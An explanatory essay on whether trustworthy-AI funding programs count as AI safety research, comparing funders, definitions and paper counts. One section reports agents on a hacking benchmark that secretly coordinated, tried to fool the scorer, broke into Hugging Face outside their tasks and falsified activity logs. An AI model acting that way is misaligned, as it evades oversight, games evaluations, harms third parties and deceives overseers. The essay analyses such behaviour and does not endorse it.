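# Do trustworthy and responsible AI programs count as AI safety research?

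## What do trustworthy-AI programs fund, and why is their classification disputed?

Trustworthy AI is a broad label for research meant to make AI systems reliable, explainable, fair, private, secure and accountable. Some funders and companies call it "responsible AI". Governments in Europe and the United States fund this research through dedicated programs. These programs cover both statisticians studying biased loan decisions and engineers studying self-driving cars.

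"AI safety" can mean research on preventing any harm from AI systems, from a biased credit score to a catastrophe. It can also have a narrower meaning, which is research on preventing severe or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Advanced AI here means general-purpose systems at or beyond the current frontier, including agents that act with little supervision. Trustworthy-AI programs fit the broad sense more or less by definition, but people disagree about whether they fit the narrow one. This disagreement comes up whenever somebody tries to add up what a government spends on AI safety.

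### Where the label comes from

Trustworthy AI got its official European definition on 8 April 2019, when a High-Level Expert Group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group held that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and broke this down into seven requirements, which it turned into a self-assessment checklist for developers in July 2020. People worried about catastrophe also contributed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the 52 experts and that two of its researchers gave advice.

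The American counterpart comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's risk management framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST is now revising the framework. The European and American lists divide the field differently but cover roughly the same research areas, or components.

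| Component | Aim of the research | Nearest heading, European Commission | Nearest heading, NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system performs well on unfamiliar or deliberately hostile inputs. | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Security | Attackers cannot corrupt the training data, steal the model or take over the system. | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient |
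| Safety engineering (functional safety) | Engineers can show that a product's failures are rare and contained enough for use. | Technical robustness and safety | Safe |
| Explainable AI | A person can get a reason for a model's output. | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable |
| Fairness | The system does not put people at an unjust disadvantage because of the group they belong to. | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
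| Privacy | Nobody can extract or infer personal information that people have not agreed to disclose. | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Ethics, law and society (ELSI) | Scholars work out a technology's ethical, legal and societal implications, including who answers for harm. | Human agency and oversight; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | Accountable and transparent |

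NIST bundles these characteristics deliberately. It argues that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable, as is an accurate but opaque one, and that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. The bundling makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool, but it's awkward for anyone trying to sort research by the risk it reduces, because they have to separate the characteristics first.

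Both lists also apply to AI systems of any kind, from a model that ranks job applicants to a frontier model running thousands of agents. Neither treats highly capable systems as a separate problem, though a few passages come close to the concerns of people who study advanced AI. The European group asked for human oversight and for benefits that extend to future generations, and NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behavior.

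### What the American programs paid for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, has run several trustworthy-AI programs. The most plainly labeled is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. It started in May 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST, according to Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*. NSF announced it as one of seven new AI institutes with combined funding of $140 million. Its founders wanted to bring ethics, human rights and the views of marginalized communities into AI development, and to find out which technical fixes and policies deserve trust. The institute brings together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists from four universities.

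The Fairness in AI program was narrower. NSF ran it with Amazon, which paid part of the cost and had no say in choosing projects. In the last call, in 2021, NSF offered $600,000 to $1 million per project and required that fairness clearly drive the work. It told applicants to try a different NSF program if their main interest was differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what a data release reveals about any one person. In 2022, NSF announced the final group of 13 projects, with up to $9.5 million in funding. They included work on speech recognition for a wider range of speakers, risk scores in juvenile justice, and graduate admissions.

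The program closest to the narrow sense of AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF offered $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, in partnership with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), lists among the behaviors to prevent "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to how researchers on advanced AI describe their central worry. It also mentions reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. (Researchers now call this mechanistic interpretability: working out what computations happen inside a neural network. Explainable AI has the more modest goal of giving a user a reason for an output.)

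NSF excluded projects from that program if they would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy on standard tasks. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which many other definitions of AI safety would include.

NSF's first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, looked more conventional than the call for proposals. Most went to projects on robots, vehicles, power systems or the control methods behind them. A Harvard project dealt directly with generative AI such as ChatGPT, and a team at UCLA and the University of Illinois worked on systems that generate sequences. Two of the awards involved a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, December 2023). So even a program with safety in its name and funders who care about advanced AI spent much of its first round on quite different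 systems.

### What still runs

TRAILS awarded its fourth round of seed funding in August 2026, giving just over $515,000 to five projects (Ventsias, 2026). NSF has archived both Fairness in AI and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so neither takes new proposals. This is weak evidence that NSF deliberately cut them, because it had planned Safe Learning-Enabled Systems for two fiscal years from the start and made the last Fairness in AI awards in 2022.

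NSF's later funding shows a clearer change. The solicitation that produced TRAILS, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, had a separate theme for "Trustworthy AI". In the most recent one, NSF asked for institutes on astronomy, materials research and "Strengthening AI". When NSF announced a $100 million round in July 2025, it spoke of American leadership and workforce skills. One institute in that round, led by Brown University, works on AI assistants meant to be safer and more adaptable. The same year, NSF declined to renew AI2ES, an institute for AI in weather and climate that had received about $20 million over five years. In FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, a retired government meteorologist said the institute had worked on making AI forecasts that forecasters would understand and trust.

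Some components of trustworthy AI are still funded under other names. NSF's long-standing program Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace is open for proposals with a target date of January 2027. NSF expects to spend $60 million on it but has paused the part that funded education. In mid-2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Forge, a program for university teams working on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control. They define "control" to include groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which is clearly AI safety in the narrow sense. The program's stated purpose is national security, and its three areas do not include fairness or privacy.

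Counting grants by program name will probably get harder. The National Science Board, which approves NSF policy, wants to cut the number of solicitations by at least half, according to the University of Illinois Chicago notice *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations*. In August 2026, NSF moved $1.5 billion into fewer, broader solicitations. A robustness grant funded through a general computer science solicitation has no program name that identifies it as trustworthy-AI research.

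### What the European calls pay for

The European Union funds trustworthy AI mainly through Horizon Europe, its research program for 2021 to 2027. A typical call, "Explainable and Robust AI", was open from April to September 2024 with a budget of €15 million, or €7.5 million per project, according to Dham's *Explainable & Robust AI*. The Commission had cancelled an earlier €30 million version in November 2023, according to Ideal-ist, an information service for applicants.

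*Explainable and Robust AI*, a call published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, shows how a single grant can bundle these areas. The Commission wanted basic research on robustness and explanation, and noted that existing explainable-AI methods normally cannot account for the outputs of generative models. It also expected applicants to include, where appropriate, social scientists who could address gender and racial bias, and to build in ethics principles from the earliest stages of design. A project that did all this would combine work on robustness, explainable AI, fairness and ethics, with no obvious way to split its budget among them.

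A much larger call followed in January 2026. *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes €221.8 million for "trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) services and innovative data services". The same money also supports robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds. ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) adds that more than €40 million goes to the Open Internet Stack, a set of software for European digital infrastructure, but gives no separate figure for trustworthy AI. The headline amount is almost fifteen times that of the call two years earlier, but most of the increase could be for quantum hardware and data services rather than trustworthy AI.

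The label also covers a broad range of individual projects. HaDEA, the agency that manages many of these grants, presents six examples in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). TRUMAN develops defenses against attacks on the security, privacy and fairness of AI systems, which is what most people would expect of a trustworthy-AI project. TURING builds generative models that respect the laws of physics, for use in nuclear energy, particle physics and weather forecasting.

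### What counts as advanced-AI risk

Advanced-AI risk means large-scale harm from advanced AI, through misuse, loss of human control or wide social disruption. Until recently, most examples of lost control were thought experiments or small laboratory demonstrations. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The most detailed outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked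 for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one of them began using that store as a message board. About 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they started trying to fool it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, most of them by the afternoon of 11 July, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify their activity records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts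 they evaluated.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it matters here because the agents coordinated, left the boundaries set for them and tampered with the evidence, which are elements of loss of control on a small scale. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

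### How adjacent research could help

A fairness audit of OpenAI's models would not have stopped the break-in, but fairness research, like any other component of trustworthy-AI programs, could still be relevant to advanced-AI risk in other ways.

A technique built for one kind of system may also work on advanced AI. One of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants went to a Princeton team building a supervisor that continuously monitors a robot's actions and intervenes when they become unsafe. If the same design could catch a software agent leaving its sandbox, the grant would have provided some protection against advanced-AI risk. Testing the design on such an agent would show whether it can.

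**It makes rules enforceable.** A regulator can't enforce a requirement if nobody knows how to measure compliance. NIST argues that explainable systems are easier to monitor, document, audit and govern. If that holds for frontier models, research on explanation would help even where it doesn't directly prevent failures. An existing rule for advanced AI that depends on the method would be evidence of this benefit.

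**It trains researchers and builds institutions.** The students and research groups that grants support can later turn to advanced AI. NSF said that Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was meant to create a community of researchers. This route is the easiest to claim and the hardest to check, since almost any computer science grant trains someone who might later work on safety. Supporting the claim requires evidence that people moved into safety work and would not have done so without the program.

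There are three positions on how much trustworthy-AI research to count as AI safety research. The first is to count all of it. The second is to count part of it, either because only some components qualify or because money spent on it should count for less than money spent on research aimed directly at advanced-AI risk. The third is to count none of it, however useful it may be for other purposes.

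Classifying a few NSF grants differently can change the total for American AI safety funding by as much as $49.5 million. That is the sum of TRAILS, the last round of Fairness in AI and the planned budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Counting only Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would add $20 million.

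## What do existing definitions of AI safety research include?

Most of the rules now used to decide which papers or grants count as AI safety research include robustness and interpretability. The rules differ on whether to include fairness, privacy and ethics, which make up a good part of what trustworthy-AI programs fund.

### Research on failures in use

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has one of the most detailed definitions. It counts a paper as AI safety research if the paper is "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" and do so "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". The idea is that a system can do well in the laboratory and then fail in use, because the real data differ from the training data or because somebody feeds it malicious inputs.

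Research on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems ordinarily counts under this rule. Research on undesired bias also counts, because ETO assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that developers don't want their systems to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, the designers of a credit-scoring algorithm presumably don't mean it to discriminate illegally by race. If it does, it has failed at its intended function, as a self-driving car has when it kills someone.

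ETO also requires the research to bear "directly and proximately" on how deployed systems behave, and most of its exclusions follow from this. An argument that utilitarianism is the best moral theory doesn't count, even if a developer might build on it, but a method for making a system follow utilitarian values probably does. Most policy research is excluded because it deals with other people's incentives to build safer systems rather than how to build them.

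ETO also excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning. It treats this as part of a wider exclusion of work on producing inputs responsibly, such as training data, unless those inputs affect what the system does once deployed. This is the least convincing of ETO's reasons, because a deployed model that reveals somebody's medical records has an adverse side effect on any ordinary reading. The word "most" leaves room for research on preventing that.

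ETO's requirement that harms be direct also excludes some research on advanced-AI risk. ETO would not count an article on how large-scale AI deployment might eventually destabilize certain types of government, because the harm is too indirect. Yet wide social disruption is one of the main forms that advanced-AI risk could take. So although ETO's definition includes work that the narrow one leaves out, such as a study of biased hiring software, it does not cover everything in the narrow one.

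ETO describes its definition as intentionally broad. Its parent center, CSET, had earlier covered only three areas in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*: robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to learn what its objective should be). CSET noted that other kinds of safety work existed.

To apply the current definition to the whole literature, ETO had staff label a sample of articles by hand, then trained a classifier to reproduce their labels. ETO asks readers to treat the results as estimates. The data now cover 2019 through 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. ETO's results page, *AI safety*, reports 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

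ETO notes that trustworthy AI research and AI safety research overlap but don't cover exactly the same ground. Its *Who cares about trust?* describes a search by two CSET researchers, Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, who used keywords from NIST's framework and found 18 clusters of related articles, with 29,858 articles over five years. At the time, ETO's own count of AI safety articles for a five-year period was about 30,000. The match is partly coincidence, because Toney and Probasco kept only clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles fit their search, and a different threshold would have given a different total.

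### Research that reduces any harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Their definition is broader than ETO's in most respects. It covers bias, surveillance, privacy and economic harm, as well as theoretical and policy work that ETO would mostly reject, such as a proposal to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

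They defend this rule against two other definitions, one that covers only catastrophic risks from future systems and one that treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the content of its training text. Under the definition limited to catastrophic risks, researchers who study present models have to argue that their results will carry over to future ones. If two teams ran much the same experiments, only the team that made this argument would count as doing AI safety.

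This is a good objection to any count that relies on how researchers frame their work. It also applies to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own rule, which depends on researchers' aims, but that rule is much easier to meet because most researchers could easily say that they want to reduce some harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about consequences is weaker, at least as a guide to budgets. They imagine a research community that follows their definition and funds whatever reduces harm most, and they conclude that it would do better than one restricted to catastrophes. But a definition only determines which projects are eligible. A funder could adopt the broad definition and still choose badly among the eligible projects, or keep a narrow AI safety budget and pay for fairness research from another one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic harm will turn out not to deserve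 priority over other work, but people can accept their definition without sharing that empirical judgment.

Even the broadest of these definitions, which requires research to aim at reducing harm, leaves out some of the ethics research that trustworthy-AI programs fund. Research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, for example, need not have that aim. The same is true of research on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, or on giving people explanations simply because they deserve reasons for decisions about them.

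### What a review of 383 papers can show

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also argue for an inclusive field, but they start from a literature review. They worry that tying AI safety to human extinction excludes researchers who approach safety from other directions and misleads the public about the field. They also think it makes people who doubt extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general.

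They ran their search on 1 November 2023 in Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. To appear in the results, a paper needed three things in its title, abstract or keywords:

- a term for AI or machine learning
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "deploy" (an easy condition, since "model", "data" and "system" also satisfied it)

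This produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by snowball sampling, which here meant following citations outward from 11 influential papers. They then screened titles and abstracts, and finally full texts, dropping papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear need for safe AI as a motivation, or were too tied to one application to be of general use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

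Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that perform badly when some training labels are wrong. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, along with papers directly about extinction. They conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety practice in fields such as aviation.

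The search words helped to produce this ranking. "Robust" is a standard term in statistics, and authors use it for a classifier that copes with noise and outliers, so a search for it finds many papers about noise. The search did not include "fair", "bias", "privacy" or "explain", so papers on those topics got in only if they also used one of the chosen words. It didn't include "catastrophic" or "existential" either. The manual screening removed papers with no safety motive, but screeners who understand safety broadly will accept a broad range of motives.

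The choice of databases matters as much as the search criteria. Researchers concerned with advanced AI publish much of their work as preprints, company reports and posts on forums such as LessWrong. The databases miss most of this work, and snowball sampling recovered only some of it, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Some other choices did not favor the broad view. The 11 starting papers included well-known work on aligning advanced AI, and the screening removed papers about a single application, which would have increased the count of ordinary safety engineering.

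The date of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search is a bigger problem now than it was at the time. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count that uses a narrow definition, lists 215 safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 through 2023 and 2,113 since then. About nine in ten of those papers appeared after the search.

Their review shows that by 2023 many researchers were already working on the safety of ordinary AI systems and described their motives in those terms, so AI safety has historically meant more than preventing extinction. This history doesn't settle whether a government should count its grants on noisy training labels in a total for advanced-AI risk, because that depends on what the total is for. Kasirzadeh's own preference, in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, is to keep unlikely catastrophes in view while focusing mainly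 on risks that people can already measure, but a search of the literature can't show whether those are the right priorities.

### Research on advanced AI only

Funding overviews written for donors who worry about catastrophe count only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, on the grounds that it is more neglected and more important in the long run. They leave out work on fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and effects on the labor market.

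This definition is hard to apply to government grants, even though it sounds strict. One overview of funding for 2024 included a full year of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, or $10 million, although few of the program's first awards dealt with advanced AI. Someone who had read only the call for proposals could easily make the same choice.

The 2026 conference count instead classified papers individually. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019 into four classes. One class covered explainable AI, truthfulness and reliability, and another covered ethics and fairness. Neither counted as safety. The count found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. Their share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come.

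Even so, this narrow count includes many papers on two components of trustworthy AI. Interpretability is its biggest subject, with 657 papers, and adversarial robustness has 298. The count leaves out work on explanation and reliability that has less to do with frontier models. Its creators admit that the boundary is fuzzy. They also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this poorly and that human judgments can conflict.

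ETO's total is about 24 times the conference count, partly because ETO searches the whole English-language literature and the conference count covers only three venues.

Both counts use the name "AI safety". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on extinction risk, argued in 2020 that such different things need different names. By "AI safety" he means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any kind, whether the system is a self-driving car or a superintelligence. "AI existential safety" means preventing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction or worse. He accepts that existential safety is a special case of AI safety, and that a shared name might help to build coalitions. But he wants to keep both terms, for reasons that have to do with how people use words as well as with research:

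- As safety research becomes more popular, people will use "AI safety" in its everyday sense, so a special meaning won't last.
- Existential safety deserves direct attention, which it won't get if people keep confusing it with the safety of self-driving cars.
- General AI safety is worth having as a principle that almost everyone can support, and around which people can form alliances and share ideas.

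The distinction appealed to other people concerned with extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post prompted by a podcast interview with Critch, called on that community to adopt more precise terms. Critch's prediction about usage has only partly come true. ETO uses "AI safety" in roughly its everyday sense, but the 2026 conference count still applies it only to frontier systems and misalignment.

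Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this solution. They oppose any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, because they want researchers on bias and researchers on catastrophe to publish in the same places and advise the same politicians. Critch cares more about guiding technical work toward preventing extinction, and he scores research areas by how much they help with that.

The two views are easier to reconcile in a budget, since a government can publish both a broad total and a narrow one. However, Critch's term would make the narrow total too small, because it would exclude harms that fall far short of extinction. For example, a cyberattack by AI agents that shut down a country's hospitals would be left out, even though it is an advanced-AI risk in the sense used here.

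### What the choice does to a budget

*Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, classifies real grants on which some of these rules can be tried. It covers fiscal years 2018 to 2022 at NSF's computer science directorate, the main source of AI funding within NSF. A keyword search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. The Federation drew 100 at random from each year, read the 500 titles and abstracts, removed the grants that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by hand according to their main goal. Four categories counted as trustworthy AI: robustness (including safety), interpretability, fairness and privacy. Most of the money went to the other two categories, new capabilities and applications of AI in other fields.

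Trustworthy AI received roughly 10 to 15% of AI funding each year, with no clear trend. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary goal raises the figure to about 18%. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Only privacy's share changed much. It grew from 0.1% to about 5% according to the Federation's summary, but from under 1% to over 6% according to the body of the analysis. The Federation could not explain the increase.

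The Federation put NSF's dedicated trustworthy-AI programs at around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million for AI. When it read abstracts instead of counting named programs, its estimate was four to six times as high.

These shares are rough. Each year's sample includes at most 100 AI grants, so a 2% share may represent only one or two grants, and a few large awards could account for much of the rise in privacy's share. The Federation also warns that the sorting depended on individual judgment and that abstracts don't describe everything a project plans to do.

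Suppose a funder spends $800 million a year on AI research. This amount is realistic because GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 with More to Come* puts NSF's AI-related funding at over $800 million in fiscal 2023. The table applies the Federation's shares to this amount, with 5% for privacy.

| Research area | Share of AI funding | All four areas | ETO's rule | Robustness and interpretability only |
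|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6% | $48 million | $48 million | $48 million |
| Interpretability | 2% | $16 million | $16 million | $16 million |
| Fairness | 2% | $16 million | $16 million | Not counted |
| Privacy | 5% | $40 million | Not counted | Not counted |
| **Total** | **15%** | **$120 million** | **$80 million** | **$64 million** |

The sum is only illustrative, because the shares come from one directorate's grants between 2018 and 2022, while the $800 million stands for a whole agency's AI funding. The ETO column is also approximate, because ETO would count a few privacy projects and some topics that the Federation didn't separate out, such as human-computer interaction.

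Privacy accounts for the whole difference between $120 million and $80 million, so a definition that excludes it lowers the 2022 total by a third. If privacy's share had stayed at its 2018 level of under 1%, counting all four areas would have given less than $88 million, and excluding privacy would have made little difference.

None of the three totals measures AI safety in the narrow sense. The Federation sorted grants by topic, so a project on a crop-monitoring drone and a project on a frontier language model can both appear in the robustness row. Research on advanced AI could account for most of the $64 million or almost none of it. To find out, someone would have to check the abstracts and record what kind of system each project studies.

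## How far do AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on the same problems?

Trustworthy-AI programs fund AI ethics and AI safety researchers, among others. Ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that no one is accountable for. Safety researchers study how AI systems malfunction, escape control or help people do damage. If the two groups already worked on the same problems, it would matter less which one received a grant. Two studies of several thousand papers each estimate the overlap, one from co-authorship and the other from the papers' topics.

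### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that only 9.5% of 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics contained terms from both fields. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, nine on machine learning or language processing in general and three specializing in ethics, fairness or security. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, kept the papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author the same way, using the terms in all of that author's papers.

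The main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that stay inside one group. It was 83.1% among authors. It would have been about 50% if they had chosen co-authors without regard to group, so they do prefer to work within their own group.

The 83.1% figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear how Roytburg and Miller counted mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network (those with at least two papers). The percentages they report (73.5% for safety authors, 68.2% for ethics authors and 83.1% overall) are consistent to the decimal if every author counts as either safety or ethics. Out of 1,000 collaborations, about 469 would then be between two safety authors, 362 between two ethics authors and 169 between one of each. So Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left mixed authors out of the calculation or to have assigned them to the side they leaned toward.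 If they left them out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the authors in the network. If they assigned them to a side, many collaborations counted as inside one group involve people who use both vocabularies.

Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that share an author. Homophily was lower here, at 71.2%. For safety papers alone it was 46.5%, so more than half of their links led to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attributed this to a small number of authors who publish in both fields.

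Roytburg and Miller describe the connection between the fields as fragile. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety author to each ethics author and checked whose names came up. In their abstract, they write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these connections, but the corresponding table gives 88.1% and refers to the best-connected 5% of authors, not papers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still accounted for 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have very many co-authors, as in any research network. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 AI safety papers by a group of social science PhD students, describes a similar pattern within AI safety alone, where a few researchers with several affiliations hold the network together.

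The distances between safety and ethics authors are also smaller than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. Five or fewer co-author steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected that closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

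### Where the labels come from

Different keyword lists could have produced a different divide. Roytburg and Miller put "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" on the ethics list, and robustness, interpretability and explainability on the safety list. Describing a robustness method as "trustworthy AI" could therefore change a paper's classification from pure safety to mixed. The ethics list also includes "meaningful human control", although NSF and DARPA use that phrase to describe one aim of AI Forge, a program that clearly deals with advanced AI.

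The keyword lists also matched many irrelevant papers. In Roytburg and Miller's test on 225 papers, the false positive rate was 41% for the safety terms and 56% for the ethics terms. So they added the language model, which agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time about which papers to keep. But they still used keyword counts to classify the remaining papers as pure or mixed.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified papers from many of the same conferences and compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers in both studies. They agreed with 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. They put another 31% of the papers labeled safety under reliability and explanation for ordinary systems, and 32% under general machine learning. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Roytburg and Miller count many kinds of robustness and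 verification work as safety, while Silva and Oduro reserve "AI safety" for work on highly capable systems, which is close to the narrow sense. The 83.1% figure therefore mostly describes a boundary between ethics and technical reliability research. Nobody has calculated the same figure for people who work on risks from advanced AI.

Conference papers are an incomplete record of safety researchers outside academia. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why they avoided the usual venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Including these researchers would probably make the divide between AI ethics and AI safety research look wider.

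### What the papers are about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers rather than the people in each field. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the AIES and FAccT conferences from 2018 onward. The 1,780 safety papers combine the collection behind Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review of 383 papers with work, including preprints, from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. The search ended in July 2025.

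The researchers separately listed 60 risks and 79 remedies for ethics, and 56 risks and 70 remedies for safety. One of them then read the papers' titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories. They found the overlaps in a second pass, when an ethics paper could receive a category from the safety list and vice versa.

Some risks are discussed almost exclusively in one literature. In ethics papers, these are automated decisions that people can't challenge, algorithms that manage workers, data collection without consent, and the unequal effects of AI on the environment. In safety papers, they are agents that improve themselves, tampering with an agent's reward signal, collusion between agents, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

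Seven risks are common to both, although the two fields tend to study different sides of them.

| Shared risk | Typical ethics research | Typical safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that people can't interpret | Missing or unhelpful explanations of automated decisions | Understanding and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Wrongly specified requirements or abilities | Misunderstandings between people and AI; biases that emerge in use | Mistaken assumptions about how a system works or should work |
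| Poor benchmarks and irreproducible results | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests capture poor performance, misuse and loss of control |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, and illegal or abusive content | What models memorize and how they generalize |
| Data that change after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
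| Malicious use | A newer interest, including attacks that bypass a model's safeguards | A much larger body of work on attacks and defenses |

Most of the risks both fields study can arise with almost any machine learning system. Nearly all the risks most specific to loss of control are studied mainly by safety researchers. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated with one another and falsified records, and research on either problem would have been unlikely to appear at an ethics conference. So the two fields can share many topics but overlap little on advanced-AI risk.

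The remedies overlap as well. Researchers in both fields try to find out what people value and build it into AI, and they audit AI systems and test them for harmful behavior. Ethics researchers also design systems with the people those systems affect, which safety researchers rarely do. Most mechanistic interpretability is safety research, and so is monitoring a model's written reasoning for problems.

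Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's choice of sources makes the fields look more different than they are. Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at general machine learning and language conferences, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out of their ethics collection. Almost half of the ethics papers at two of the biggest machine learning conferences are about privacy, while AIES and FAccT publish much more on governance, participation and accountability. The missing papers are therefore likely to be more technical and closer in method to safety research than the ones included.

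Narrower categories would have produced fewer shared risks. For example, "data that change after training" covers both a lending model that becomes unfair when its applicants change and a robot that fails in an unfamiliar building. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that nobody independently checked this part of the coding.

### Are the two fields converging?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts over time. They used a program that turns each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measured how close the two fields were in each year.

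This could be real convergence. Once millions of people were using chatbots, safety researchers had more reason to study offensive output and conflicting human preferences, which ethics researchers already cared about. But researchers in both fields also write much more about language models than they used to, and two abstracts about chatbots will resemble each other even if one is about stereotypes and the other about sabotage. AI-assisted writing may also be making abstracts more similar in style.

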